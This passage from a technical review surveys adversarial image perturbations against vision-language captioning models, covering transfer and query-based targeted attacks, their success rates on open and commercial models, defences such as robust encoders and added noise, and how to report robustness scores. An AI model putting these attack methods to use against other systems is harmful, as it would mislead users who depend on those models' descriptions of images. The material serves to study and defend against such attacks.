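The paper also tested two simple captioning models that differed only in the size of the decoder's memory. At the smallest setting, they kept 31% and 28% of their CIDEr scores (calculated for this reference), so the decoder's size hardly mattered. The attacker knew the encoder in all of these tests, so the attack was gray-box.

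### Towards a text or towards a picture

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, computed perturbations on public models such as CLIP and tested them on other vision-language models. They compared two objectives, where E is the surrogate's image encoder, T is its text encoder and the dot product measures similarity:

- Text matching (MF-it): choose δ to make E(x + δ) · T(target caption) as large as possible.
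- Image matching (MF-ii): choose δ to make E(x + δ) · E(target picture) as large as possible.

The attacker has only a target caption, so they generate a target image from it with a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion. Zhao and colleagues paired each clean ImageNet image with a random COCO caption. They allowed perturbations of up to 8/255 and ran 100 PGD steps.

With CLIP's ViT-B/32 as the surrogate, text matching raised the similarity between picture and target caption from 0.142 to 0.570, while image matching raised it to only 0.302. Generated pictures of the target scenes averaged 0.313, so the photographs altered by text matching matched the captions almost twice as well as pictures of the scenes did. The text-matching attack therefore probably exploited quirks of that one encoder. Zhao and colleagues also suspect overfitting, because image matching did better on all six victim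 models.

The table shows the average similarity between the victim model's answer and the target caption, measured with five CLIP text encoders. The last column gives the results for a refinement that queries the victim model.

| Victim | Clean picture | Text matching | Image matching | Image matching plus queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
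| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

These results are average similarities, although the paper's abstract reports a "surprisingly high success rate", and they vary widely. Image matching worked well on BLIP and UniDiffuser but raised the score on LLaVA by only 0.012. One row of the original results may also contain a copying error. The text-matching scores for BLIP and BLIP-2 match to three decimals under all five encoders, which is very unlikely for two different models.

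### Refining the picture with queries

An attacker who can send many pictures to the victim can estimate a gradient without reading any weights. Let s(x) be the similarity between the victim's answer for picture x and the target caption, measured with a public text encoder. The attacker adds N small random changes to the picture, each in a direction dₙ and of size σ, and computes

gradient of s ≈ (1 / Nσ) × Σ [s(x + σdₙ) − s(x)] × dₙ

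The attacker gives each direction a positive weight if it brings the caption closer to the target and a negative weight if it takes the caption further away. Because captions consist of whole words, a tiny change to the picture often leaves the caption unchanged and contributes nothing to the estimate. The attacker therefore needs many queries. Zhao and colleagues used 100 random changes for each of eight steps, or about 800 queries per picture.

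The queries helped most where transfer had failed. Img2Prompt's score rose from 0.476 to 0.791 and LLaVA's from 0.400 to 0.542. The poor transfer results for these two models therefore reflect the surrogate more than the models' robustness. On UniDiffuser, dividing a fixed budget between transfer and queries worked better than using it all on either.

However, the attack increases the similarity between text vectors, and the evaluation uses CLIP's text encoders to measure the same kind of similarity. Some of the gain may therefore come from wording that scores highly with these encoders. The operator of a commercial service could also notice hundreds of nearly identical pictures from one customer.

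### What Chain of Attack adds

Xie and colleagues return to using transfer alone, without querying the victim model. Their Chain of Attack method represents each picture by a weighted mixture of its image vector and the text vector of its caption. At every step, a public captioning model writes a new caption for the altered picture, so the mixture reflects what the picture currently seems to show. The attack alters the picture to move this mixture towards the target's and away from the clean picture's. Before the attack, a language model shortens each target caption to its main objects and actions.

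The method clearly improves on image matching for smaller captioning models. For LLaVA-1.5, the result depends on whether success means reaching the target caption or making the caption wrong in any way, so the table shows the two separately. The "target reached" figures are this reference's own calculation, which assumes, as before, that the paper's "targeted" rate gives half a point to captions that are wrong but don't match the target.

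| Victim | Target reached, image matching | Target reached, Chain of Attack | Any wrong caption, image matching | Any wrong caption, Chain of Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 67.4% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 99.5% |
| SmallCap | 42.0% | 47.1% | 52.2% | 66.5% |
| UniDiffuser | 81.6% | 89.5% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 0.5% | 0.6% | 4.7% | 28.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 0.3% | 0.3% | 6.9% | 24.3% |

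Chain of Attack made many more of LLaVA's captions wrong but almost never produced the attacker's message. Increasing the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 32/255 only raised the average similarity from 48.7 to 49.3 out of 100 on the smaller LLaVA, and from 75.2 to 75.7 on UniDiffuser. The perturbation was already large enough for the surrogate, and enlarging it did little to help it work on a different encoder.

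### Random crops, several encoders and intermediate layers

Newer methods try to keep the perturbation from depending on a single encoder or a single view of the picture. M-Attack (2025) randomly crops and resizes the picture during the search, so the perturbation must suggest the target scene in many views, including partial ones. This probably also helps it survive resizing by a commercial service. M-Attack can use several CLIP encoders at once, so a pattern that works on only one of them helps little.

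SGHA-Attack, by Wang and colleagues, uses a text-to-image model to generate several pictures of the target scene, then moves towards a weighted mixture of those that best fit the caption. This prevents it from copying incidental details of a single picture, such as the colour of a wall. With the published setting, the mixture is practically a plain average, although the weights are supposed to favour the best pictures. Two pictures whose similarity to the caption differs by 0.1 get weights within about 2% of each other (this reference's own calculation).

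SGHA-Attack also matches features at several depths of the encoder, whereas earlier attacks matched only the final vector. At each chosen layer, it compares both the picture's overall summary and the average over its patches with those of the target pictures. Another term compares the picture's intermediate features with those of the target caption.

In tests on LLaVA, text matching alone reached the target on 27.6% of pictures. Adding several target pictures raised this to 66.1%, and adding the intermediate image features instead raised it to 92.9%. With both, the rate was 96.2%. Adding the comparison with the caption's intermediate features raised the rate by another 0.2 percentage points on LLaVA but lowered it by one point on BLIP-2.

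DarkLLM, by Sun and colleagues, removes the need for a separate search for each picture. A small language model turns an instruction, such as a request to make models interpret a picture as a given scene, into a vector. A second network turns that vector and random noise into a perturbation. Neither network receives the picture, so the attacker can add the same perturbation to any photograph. Training takes a lot of computing power, but afterwards the attacker can request a new target in words.

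The high success rates on LLaVA probably don't show how well these attacks work against an unknown model. Wang and colleagues found that even image matching reached the target on 61.0% of pictures with a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. The results of Xie and colleagues imply a rate of 0.3% for LLaVA-1.5 of the same size. Both papers used a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 100 steps.

The most likely explanation is the choice of surrogate. Xie and colleagues used CLIP's ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, while LLaVA contains a ViT-L/14. Wang and colleagues list separate layer choices for ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-G, the encoder sizes in the open models they attacked, so they probably computed each attack on an encoder similar or identical to the victim's. If so, their open-model results belong with the gray-box attacks, although the paper calls the setting black-box.

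### Targeted results on commercial models

Commercial models are a better test because their encoders are undisclosed. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues reported results for GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0 and Claude-3.5 on 100 pairs of pictures and target captions, with GPT-4 as the judge. They used three CLIP encoders as surrogates and added their method to M-Attack's procedure. Each cell gives the share of pictures for which the attack succeeded, followed by the average CLIP similarity between the model's answer and the target caption.

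| Attack and budget | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.0 | Claude-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 0.31 | 0%, 0.23 | 0%, 0.26 |
| Image matching, 8/255 | 0%, 0.36 | 0%, 0.37 | 0%, 0.28 |
| M-Attack, 8/255 | 4%, 0.42 | 3%, 0.41 | 1%, 0.29 |
| SGHA-Attack, 8/255 | 20%, 0.47 | 8%, 0.45 | 3%, 0.31 |
| Image matching, 16/255 | 0%, 0.38 | 0%, 0.37 | 0%, 0.29 |
| M-Attack, 16/255 | 47%, 0.57 | 45%, 0.55 | 7%, 0.35 |
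| SGHA-Attack, 16/255 | 79%, 0.61 | 67%, 0.61 | 26%, 0.41 |

The 79% success rate on GPT-4o requires a budget of 16/255, which is four times the larger budget in the white-box tests on OpenFlamingo and 16 times the smaller one. At 8/255, the same method reached the target on 20% of pictures. The attacks at 16/255 also ran three times as many steps, so the larger budget may not account for the whole difference.

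The larger perturbations are also easier to see. SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that is 1 for identical pictures, fell from 0.89 at 8/255 to 0.75 at 16/255. In one success that Wang and colleagues show, Claude-3.5's answer mentions a cat near a window, as the attacker wanted, but also describes the picture as a "stylized or glitchy digital rendering" with a distorted, almost 3D effect. That description would give a user good reason to distrust the picture.

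With 100 pairs, the 79% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the difference between 1% and 3% on Claude-3.5 is two pictures. The average similarities also need some caution. Image matching at 8/255 raised Gemini-2.0's average from 0.23 to 0.37, although the judge found 93% of its answers unchanged in meaning. Something other than the target must have raised the score, perhaps a difference in the answers' length or style.

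Sun and colleagues tested a newer set of models in May 2026, with about 100 pictures and a budget of 16/255. As before, an answer counted as a success if their language-model judge rated its similarity to the target above 0.3. Each cell gives the success rate and the judge's average similarity. Later papers call the transfer method of Zhao and colleagues AttackVLM.

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash |
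|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, several encoders | 2%, 0.02 | 3%, 0.01 | 3%, 0.01 | 2%, 0.02 | 2%, 0.01 |
| M-Attack, ViT-B/16 only | 43%, 0.19 | 50%, 0.20 | 26%, 0.12 | 25%, 0.11 | 21%, 0.08 |
| M-Attack, several encoders | 86%, 0.47 | 89%, 0.51 | 63%, 0.29 | 77%, 0.38 | 69%, 0.32 |
| DarkLLM, larger version | 67.7%, 0.28 | 64.6%, 0.27 | 58.6%, 0.24 | 63.6%, 0.25 | 60.6%, 0.23 |

Using several encoders doubled or tripled M-Attack's success rate on most of these models but didn't improve AttackVLM's, so adding encoders isn't enough by itself. M-Attack's random crops are the most likely explanation for the rest of the difference, although the two attacks may also differ in other settings.

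AttackVLM's low rates also provide a rough check on the judge. The judge's threshold of 0.3 is loose, but only 2% or 3% of AttackVLM's pictures passed, which suggests that answers rarely pass by coincidence. M-Attack and DarkLLM must therefore have moved most answers towards the target, even if only to a related subject.

M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o is 47% in one paper and 86% in the other, although both limited the perturbation to 16/255. The title of the paper that introduced M-Attack gives a rate of over 90% for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The judges' criteria probably explain much of the variation. A caption that shares only the target's theme can pass a similarity threshold of 0.3 but may fail when GPT-4 judges whether it is similar to the target. The target pictures and the exact release of GPT-4o may also have differed. Without a common judge and common pictures, a reader can't tell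 how much each difference contributed.

M-Attack's success rate was 23 percentage points lower on GPT-5-mini than on GPT-4o, a gap too large to be chance. This doesn't establish that newer models are more robust, because GPT-5-mini is also smaller, and the gap between the two Gemini versions is only eight points. Newer models have since superseded all of these commercial ones, so the rates may be too high or too low for current models.

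### When the picture is compressed first

Websites resize uploaded images and often resave them as JPEGs, which discards fine detail, so a captioning model rarely receives an online image exactly as the attacker saved it. Wang and colleagues tested four kinds of image processing on open models with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table shows how often SGHA-Attack still reached the target.

| Processing before captioning | UniDiffuser | BLIP-2 | LLaVA | LLaVA-NeXT |
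|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 94.7% | 96.4% | 73.4% |
| Colours reduced to 16 levels per channel | 81.7% | 73.9% | 76.4% | 44.4% |
| JPEG at quality 75 | 77.1% | 27.4% | 38.1% | 15.8% |
| ComDefend, a compression network | 56.0% | 24.3% | 18.0% | 7.4% |
| DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model | 27.2% | 18.5% | 11.9% | 3.8% |

Wang and colleagues describe their attack as robust to these defences. It usually beat the older attacks in the same test, but ordinary JPEG compression removed most of its targeted success on all six open models except UniDiffuser. These figures don't guarantee safety, because an attacker who knows that a website compresses pictures could include compression in the search. They do suggest that a success rate measured on the attacker's own files overstates the risk from pictures that pass through such a site first.

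The tests on commercial models include any processing the services apply, but not further compression by a website. The larger perturbations, at 16/255, might survive that compression better.

### Damage without a chosen caption

An untargeted attack succeeds if the hidden model no longer describes the picture correctly. DeBias-Attack, by Yu and colleagues, tries to remove the part of the gradient that reflects the surrogate more than the picture. They found that perturbations computed on random noise, or on the average of all pictures in a dataset, can still fool the surrogate. Since these inputs show hardly anything, the perturbations must exploit the surrogate's biases. They transferred fairly well to a related CLIP model but worse to ALBEF and TCL, which have different architectures.

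DeBias-Attack therefore computes two perturbations, one for the real picture and one for a noisy version of the average picture. It adds each to the real picture and computes a gradient, which gives a main gradient g and a reference gradient r. If the two point in partly the same direction, the attack removes the shared part:

corrected gradient = g − [(g · r) / (r · r)] × r

For example, if g = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), the corrected gradient is (0, 4). If g and r point in opposing directions, the attack leaves g unchanged.

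On the commercial models that Yu and colleagues tested, 62% to 68% of captions for attacked inputs fell below the mean CLIP similarity for unaltered inputs. About half might fall below that mean without an attack, so these rates can't be compared with the targeted rates above, which are near zero without one.

An attacker can save even more effort with a universal perturbation. X-Transfer, from 2025, computes one using a large pool of CLIP models as surrogates, and DarkLLM uses the same idea for its untargeted attacks. Sun and colleagues compared universal perturbations at 12/255 and, for captioning, defined "success rate" as the share of the CIDEr score that the attack removed.

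| Universal perturbation | Captioning, COCO | Captioning, Flickr30k | Image classification, seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-PGC | 11.5% | 10.5% | 64.0% |
| ETU | 17.8% | 16.2% | 63.9% |
| X-Transfer | 21.0% | 18.5% | 76.5% |
| DarkLLM | 19.3% | 19.0% | 76.5% |

Sun and colleagues write that DarkLLM slightly surpasses X-Transfer on captioning, but this is true only on Flickr30k. On COCO, X-Transfer lowered the score more.

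All of these perturbations damaged captions much less than one would expect from their classification rates. DarkLLM's 19.3% means the captions kept about four fifths of their CIDEr score. Attacks computed for each picture removed more than half of BLIP's CIDEr score with a smaller budget of 8/255.

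## Comparing models and defences: when a robustness score can be trusted

A score measured under attack is an upper limit on a captioning model's robustness. If one attack lowers the CIDEr score to 50, a better search within the same perturbation budget might lower it to 20. For the same reason, a targeted attack's success rate is a lower limit on the model's vulnerability. A tester can tighten the upper limit by running several attacks and keeping the lowest score for each picture.

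Some weak attacks are easy to spot because the model's score rises when the perturbation budget grows. A budget of 8/255 allows every perturbation that 4/255 allows, so a model's true worst score can't be higher at 8/255. Yet in one test by Malik and colleagues, LLaVA with CLIP's ordinary encoder scored 6.2% at 4/255 and 6.52% at 8/255 on questions about text in pictures. The attack at 8/255 must have missed some damaging perturbations, and a stronger attack at the same budget brought the score to 0.

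### The multi-stage attack

That stronger attack follows a procedure that Schlarmann and colleagues published in 2024. It starts with cheap attacks and saves the expensive one for the pictures that survive them:

1. Run 100 APGD steps against one reference caption at half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32 and so saves time.
2. Caption the altered pictures and set aside those with a CIDEr score below 10 on COCO, or below 2 on Flickr30k.
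3. Repeat both steps with each of the other four references, using only the remaining pictures.
4. Attack the pictures that are still left at single precision (32 bits). Use the reference that lowered each picture's score most, and start from the perturbation it produced.

In tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, the older single-reference attack overstated robustness at both 2/255 and 4/255. OpenFlamingo with the robust FARE encoder had a CIDEr score of 74.1 without an attack. At 4/255, the older attack lowered it to 55.6 and the new attack to 21.7, so the older attack makes the model appear to keep about three quarters of its caption quality when it keeps less than a third. The new attack was also faster, taking 40 minutes on average instead of about five hours.

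The thresholds make the lowest scores less precise. A COCO picture whose score falls to 9 gets no further attacks, although shuffled human captions average only about 3. If two models both score below 10, the difference between them may depend on where the attack stopped.

### Eight encoders in one model

In June 2026, Malik and colleagues used both kinds of attack to compare eight image encoders in LLaVA-1.5, with 500 pictures per dataset. Their single attack runs 100 APGD steps at half precision against one reference caption, and their ensemble is the multi-stage attack. The table gives the CIDEr scores on COCO. The last column, calculated for this report, is the share of the clean score that remained after the ensemble.

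| Encoder | Clean | Single attack, 4/255 | Single attack, 8/255 | Ensemble, 8/255 | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.30 | 12.86 | 6.34 | 1.63 | 1% |
| ViT-B/16 (AT) | 77.31 | 53.46 | 29.34 | 11.34 | 15% |
| Sim-CLIP | 106.80 | 60.68 | 38.06 | 14.96 | 14% |
| FARE | 108.69 | 67.22 | 48.55 | 17.91 | 16% |
| AdvXL-H | 106.33 | 92.06 | 70.91 | 43.90 | 41% |
| AdvXL-G | 108.42 | 95.52 | 72.16 | 45.30 | 42% |
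| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.31 | 102.26 | 80.96 | 53.14 | 44% |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.66 | 109.73 | 87.79 | 57.23 | 47% |

At 8/255, the FARE encoder keeps 45% of its clean score under the single attack but only 16% under the ensemble. Even the best encoder loses more than half its score, and an attack stronger than the ensemble could lower that score further.

The eight encoders rank in the same order under the single attack as under the ensemble, so a tester could use the single attack to screen candidates with less computation. It is less reliable for judging how much better one encoder is than another. The best encoder is about 39 points ahead of FARE under either attack, but its score is 1.8 times FARE's under the single attack and 3.2 times under the ensemble.

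A weak attack can also hide a difference between models. On OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, FARE, Sim-CLIP and ViT-B/16 (AT) were within 0.6 percentage points of each other under the single attack. Under the ensemble, Sim-CLIP scored 12.8% and the other two about 8%.

AdvXLCLIP-H is larger than CLIP's ViT-L/14, so some of its advantage may come from size. AdvXLCLIP-L is the fairer comparison because it is the same size as CLIP, FARE and Sim-CLIP, and it still scores three times as high as FARE under the ensemble.

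Another possible explanation is that the language model was not trained with FARE or Sim-CLIP, which Malik and colleagues describe as encoders to plug into an existing model. A separate test in the same paper makes this unlikely. Malik and colleagues fully fine-tuned LLaVA with each of several encoders, and under a single attack at 8/255, the model scored 46.66 with FARE, 72.69 with AdvXL-H and 75.58 with AdvXL-G.

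### How the robust encoders differ

All of the robust encoders come from adversarial training. At each step, an inner attack searches for the perturbation that raises the training loss most, and training then adjusts the encoder's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. The methods differ in what the loss compares and in how much data they use.

TeCoA trains CLIP's image encoder further on ImageNet's labelled pictures, teaching it to match an altered picture of a cat with the text "A photo of a cat" rather than with the texts for other classes. Schlarmann and colleagues point out two problems with this. The training protects only ImageNet's classes, so it may distort features for other content. The loss also uses cosine similarity, which does not depend on a vector's length, while LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use CLIP's vectors at their original length.

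FARE needs no labels. For each training picture x, it minimises

max over δ of ‖f(x + δ) − f_CLIP(x)‖²

where f is the encoder in training and f_CLIP is the original CLIP encoder, which stays fixed. Unlike TeCoA's loss, this one preserves the length of CLIP's vectors as well as their direction, so a developer can replace CLIP with FARE without retraining the rest of the model. Fine-tuning takes two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation that CLIP's own training needed.

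FARE stays closer to CLIP's original features than TeCoA does. With both encoders trained at 4/255, the average squared distance from those features on unaltered pictures was 47.6 for FARE and 292.7 for TeCoA. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the features at 4/255, the distances rose to 81.9 and 335.0, compared with 903.8 for the ordinary CLIP encoder.

*Sim-CLIP* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) replaces FARE's squared distance with cosine similarity. It also compares the altered picture's features with the clean picture's features from the encoder being trained, rather than from the original CLIP. An encoder could satisfy this loss by giving every picture the same vector. To prevent that, the method treats one of the two vectors as fixed while it adjusts the other, then swaps their roles. The loss has no term that refers to the original CLIP, so the features' compatibility with LLaVA probably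 comes from starting training at CLIP and keeping it short.

The AdvXL encoders, which don't start from CLIP, were trained adversarially on a web-scale collection of images and texts, then on ImageNet. The AdvXLCLIP encoders had only the first stage. Because their features differ from CLIP's, Malik and colleagues had to train LLaVA's connecting layer and language model to use them. ViT-B/16 (AT) was trained adversarially on ImageNet alone, without texts.

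Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on images paired with text is the critical factor and that scale without text isn't enough. Their evidence for the second claim is ViT-B/16 (AT), which is a poor test because it is a smaller encoder trained on much less data. Testing the claim would require an encoder trained adversarially on a web-scale collection of images without text. The extra ImageNet stage seems to be of little use for captioning, since AdvXLCLIP-L, which skipped it, beat the larger AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G with and without an attack.

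### Adversarial training on a fragile encoder

Developers can also adversarially train the whole vision-language model. Malik and colleagues did this during instruction tuning, the stage in which LLaVA learns to follow requests. They generated new perturbations for the training images with three PGD steps at 4/255, then trained the connecting layer and the language model to answer correctly despite them. They kept the image encoder frozen.

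With the ordinary CLIP encoder, this made the model worse both on clean images and under attack. Its average clean CIDEr score over COCO and Flickr30k fell from 100.3 to 54.8. On COCO, its score under the single attack at 8/255 fell from 6.34 to 2.28, and under the ensemble from 1.63 to 1.26.

Malik and colleagues attribute the failure to fragile visual features. The main cause is probably that the encoder is frozen. Suppose the attack changes a horse photograph so that CLIP's features resemble those of a bathroom. The language model is then trained to write about a horse from features that contain little evidence of one. Since it can't recover the missing information, it may learn to rely less on the features altogether, which would also make its captions of clean pictures worse.

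Measurements of the features support this explanation. The cosine similarity between the features of attacked pictures and their clean originals was 0.53 for the ordinary CLIP model and about 0.95 for the robust one. A language model that uses a robust encoder therefore still receives most of the right information during training.

When the same training started from AdvXLCLIP-L, it raised the average captioning score under the ensemble from 41.6 to 43.5. Malik and colleagues report that the clean average fell from 96.1 to 92.1, but their separate results for COCO and Flickr30k average 88.8, so the drop may be larger. The gain of about two points, measured on 500 pictures per dataset, is small enough that another sample might not reproduce it. The benefit was clearer for question answering, where accuracy under the ensemble rose from 25.9% to 30.2%.

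Training the encoder along with the rest of the model, instead of leaving it frozen, lowered the captioning score under the ensemble from 43.5 to 35.1. This short training seems to have undone some of the robustness the encoder gained in pretraining.

### When no targeted attack succeeds

A targeted success rate of 0% is weak evidence of robustness if the attack stopped too early. Schlarmann and colleagues tested six target captions on 25 pictures each, counting a success when the output contained the exact target. Against LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder, at 2/255, APGD succeeded in 59.3% of trials with 500 steps and in all of them with 10,000. The 500-step results varied by target, from 7 of 25 pictures (a command to send an email) to all 25 ("You are too stupid. I will not answer anymore").

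Schlarmann and colleagues therefore used 10,000 attack steps on the robust encoders too. At 4/255, the attacks succeeded in 5 of 150 trials against the TeCoA encoder trained at 2/255 and in 3 of 150 against the FARE encoder trained at 2/255. They never succeeded against the encoders trained at 4/255. The paper calls those encoders "completely robust" against these attacks, but that conclusion applies only to a perturbation budget of 4/255. Malik and colleagues found that targeted attacks at 8/255 largely succeeded against a FARE encoder trained at 4/255.

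Malik and colleagues also ran 10,000 steps, on 25 COCO pictures with three targets each, and report that LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L suppressed the attacks at both 4/255 and 8/255. A test of this size has 75 trials. Even if none succeeded, the true success rate of the same attack could be about 4%. With a true rate of p, the chance of 75 independent failures is (1 − p)⁷⁵, which falls to 5% when p is 3.9%. (The bounds in this section are this reference's own calculations.)

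The trials may not be independent, because each picture appears three times. If a picture that resists one target resists them all, the test has only 25 independent trials, and a success rate of up to 11% would be compatible with no successes. The right upper limit is probably between 4% and 11%. Using 75 different pictures would take the same computation and give a tighter limit. That limit still wouldn't cover other target captions, since three captions give little evidence about which ones are easiest to force.

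Two defences that block every target may also leave very different captions. Hossain and Imteaj attacked LLaVA with five targets and 20 trials each, at a budget of 4/255, and scored the captions with CIDEr. The last column gives the scores from their untargeted test on 500 COCO images at the same budget.

| Encoder | Trained at | Targets reached | CIDEr after the targeted attack | CIDEr after the untargeted attack |
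|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | – | 100 of 100 | 0 | 13.5 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 5 of 100 | 15.3 | 73.5 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 3 of 100 | 23.5 | 86.4 |
| Sim-CLIP | 2/255 | 1 of 100 | 45.3 | 93.5 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 0 of 100 | 64.4 | 75.6 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 0 of 100 | 75.3 | 83.5 |
| Sim-CLIP | 4/255 | 0 of 100 | 84.7 | 90.3 |

The attacks succeeded equally often against the last three encoders, but those encoders' caption scores range from 64.4 to 84.7. The TeCoA encoder trained at 2/255 blocked 95% of the attacks but still produced mostly poor captions, averaging 15.3. The success rates of 5%, 3% and 1% are too close to rank those encoders, while their caption scores differ much more.

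The two CIDEr columns also suggest that the untargeted attack was weak. An untargeted attack should lower CIDEr at least as far as a targeted attack that usually fails. Yet the TeCoA encoder trained at 2/255 scored 73.5 after the untargeted attack and 15.3 after the targeted one. The two tests used different numbers of images, which affects CIDEr but can hardly explain a gap of 58 points. Both scores are upper limits on the model's robustness, and the lower one is probably closer to the true value.

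### Adding random noise before captioning

Retraining an encoder takes a lot of compute, so Malik and colleagues also tested a defence that needs much less, adding random noise to each picture before the model captions it. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, this raised LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to levels comparable with those of robust models, and it left captions of unattacked pictures largely intact.

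Noise easily changes the features that an adversarial perturbation produces, because it disturbs the perturbation's precise pattern. It changes the features of clean pictures less. As the noise increased, the similarity between attacked and clean features rose from 0.53 to 0.71 for the ordinary model. The robust model gained little because its similarity was already about 0.95.

The defence also held up against an attacker who expects noise. At every step, this attacker adds several random noise patterns nₖ to the picture and raises the average loss:

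(1/K) × [loss(x + δ + n₁) + … + loss(x + δ + n_K)]

A perturbation optimised for its average effect over many noise patterns should also work for one that the attacker hasn't seen. Malik and colleagues built this averaging into the ensemble attack, using a range of noise that covered the defender's, but the defender's noise still improved the scores substantially.

However, they write that the results "do not extend to fully white-box adaptive adversaries", meaning attackers who know the whole defence and design the attack around it. Averaging the loss over a few noise patterns can give a poor estimate of the gradient. An attacker might do better with more patterns per step, more steps or the exact noise level. The robust score under one noise-aware attack is therefore an upper limit on true robustness, as with any attack, and probably a looser one than for an encoder without random noise.

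Changing the text prompt was less effective. Earlier research had found that warnings, such as telling the model that the picture may contain a perturbation, could help ordinary models, but it used a single APGD attack. When Malik and colleagues repeated the test with the ensemble, the gains were marginal, so the earlier result seems to have depended on a weak attack.

### What a report must state

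Published scores for the same defence can differ by a factor of two. These are the results of three papers for LLaVA-1.5 with a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, attacked at 4/255 on COCO:

| Paper | Clean CIDEr | CIDEr under attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | 102.4 | 40.9 | Multi-stage, five references |
| Malik and colleagues | 108.69 | 67.22 | 100 steps, one reference |
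| Hossain and Imteaj | 119.4 | 83.5 | Number of steps and references not given |

The clean scores differ by 17 points, so the attack isn't the only difference. Malik and colleagues retrained FARE for 336 by 336 pixel images, while the original used 224 by 224. The ranking of defences also changes between papers. On COCO at 8/255, Sim-CLIP scores higher than FARE in Hossain and Imteaj's results (44.3 to 41.6) but lower under Malik and colleagues' single attack (38.06 to 48.55).

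A reader can compare two scores only if both reports state the following:

- **Budget and scale.** The norm, the limit, the range of the colour values and the picture size.
- **Steps.** The number of steps, the step size or the rule that sets it, the number of runs per picture and the numerical precision. A plot of the score against the number of steps is better still, because it shows whether the attack had levelled off.
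- **References or targets.** For an untargeted attack, how many reference captions the attacker tried, and for a targeted attack, the exact target sentences.
- **Criterion.** The metric and its floor, or the rule for counting a success, including how it treats rewordings and captions that are wrong but miss the target.
- **Clean score.** The score of the same pictures without a perturbation, from the same model and prompt.
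- **Sample size.** The number of different pictures as well as the number of trials, with a margin of error. "0 of 75 trials, on 25 pictures" is much more informative than "0%".
- **Attacker knowledge.** Whether the attacker had the encoder's weights, the language model's weights and the prompt, and whether the attack took account of any resizing, compression or noise.
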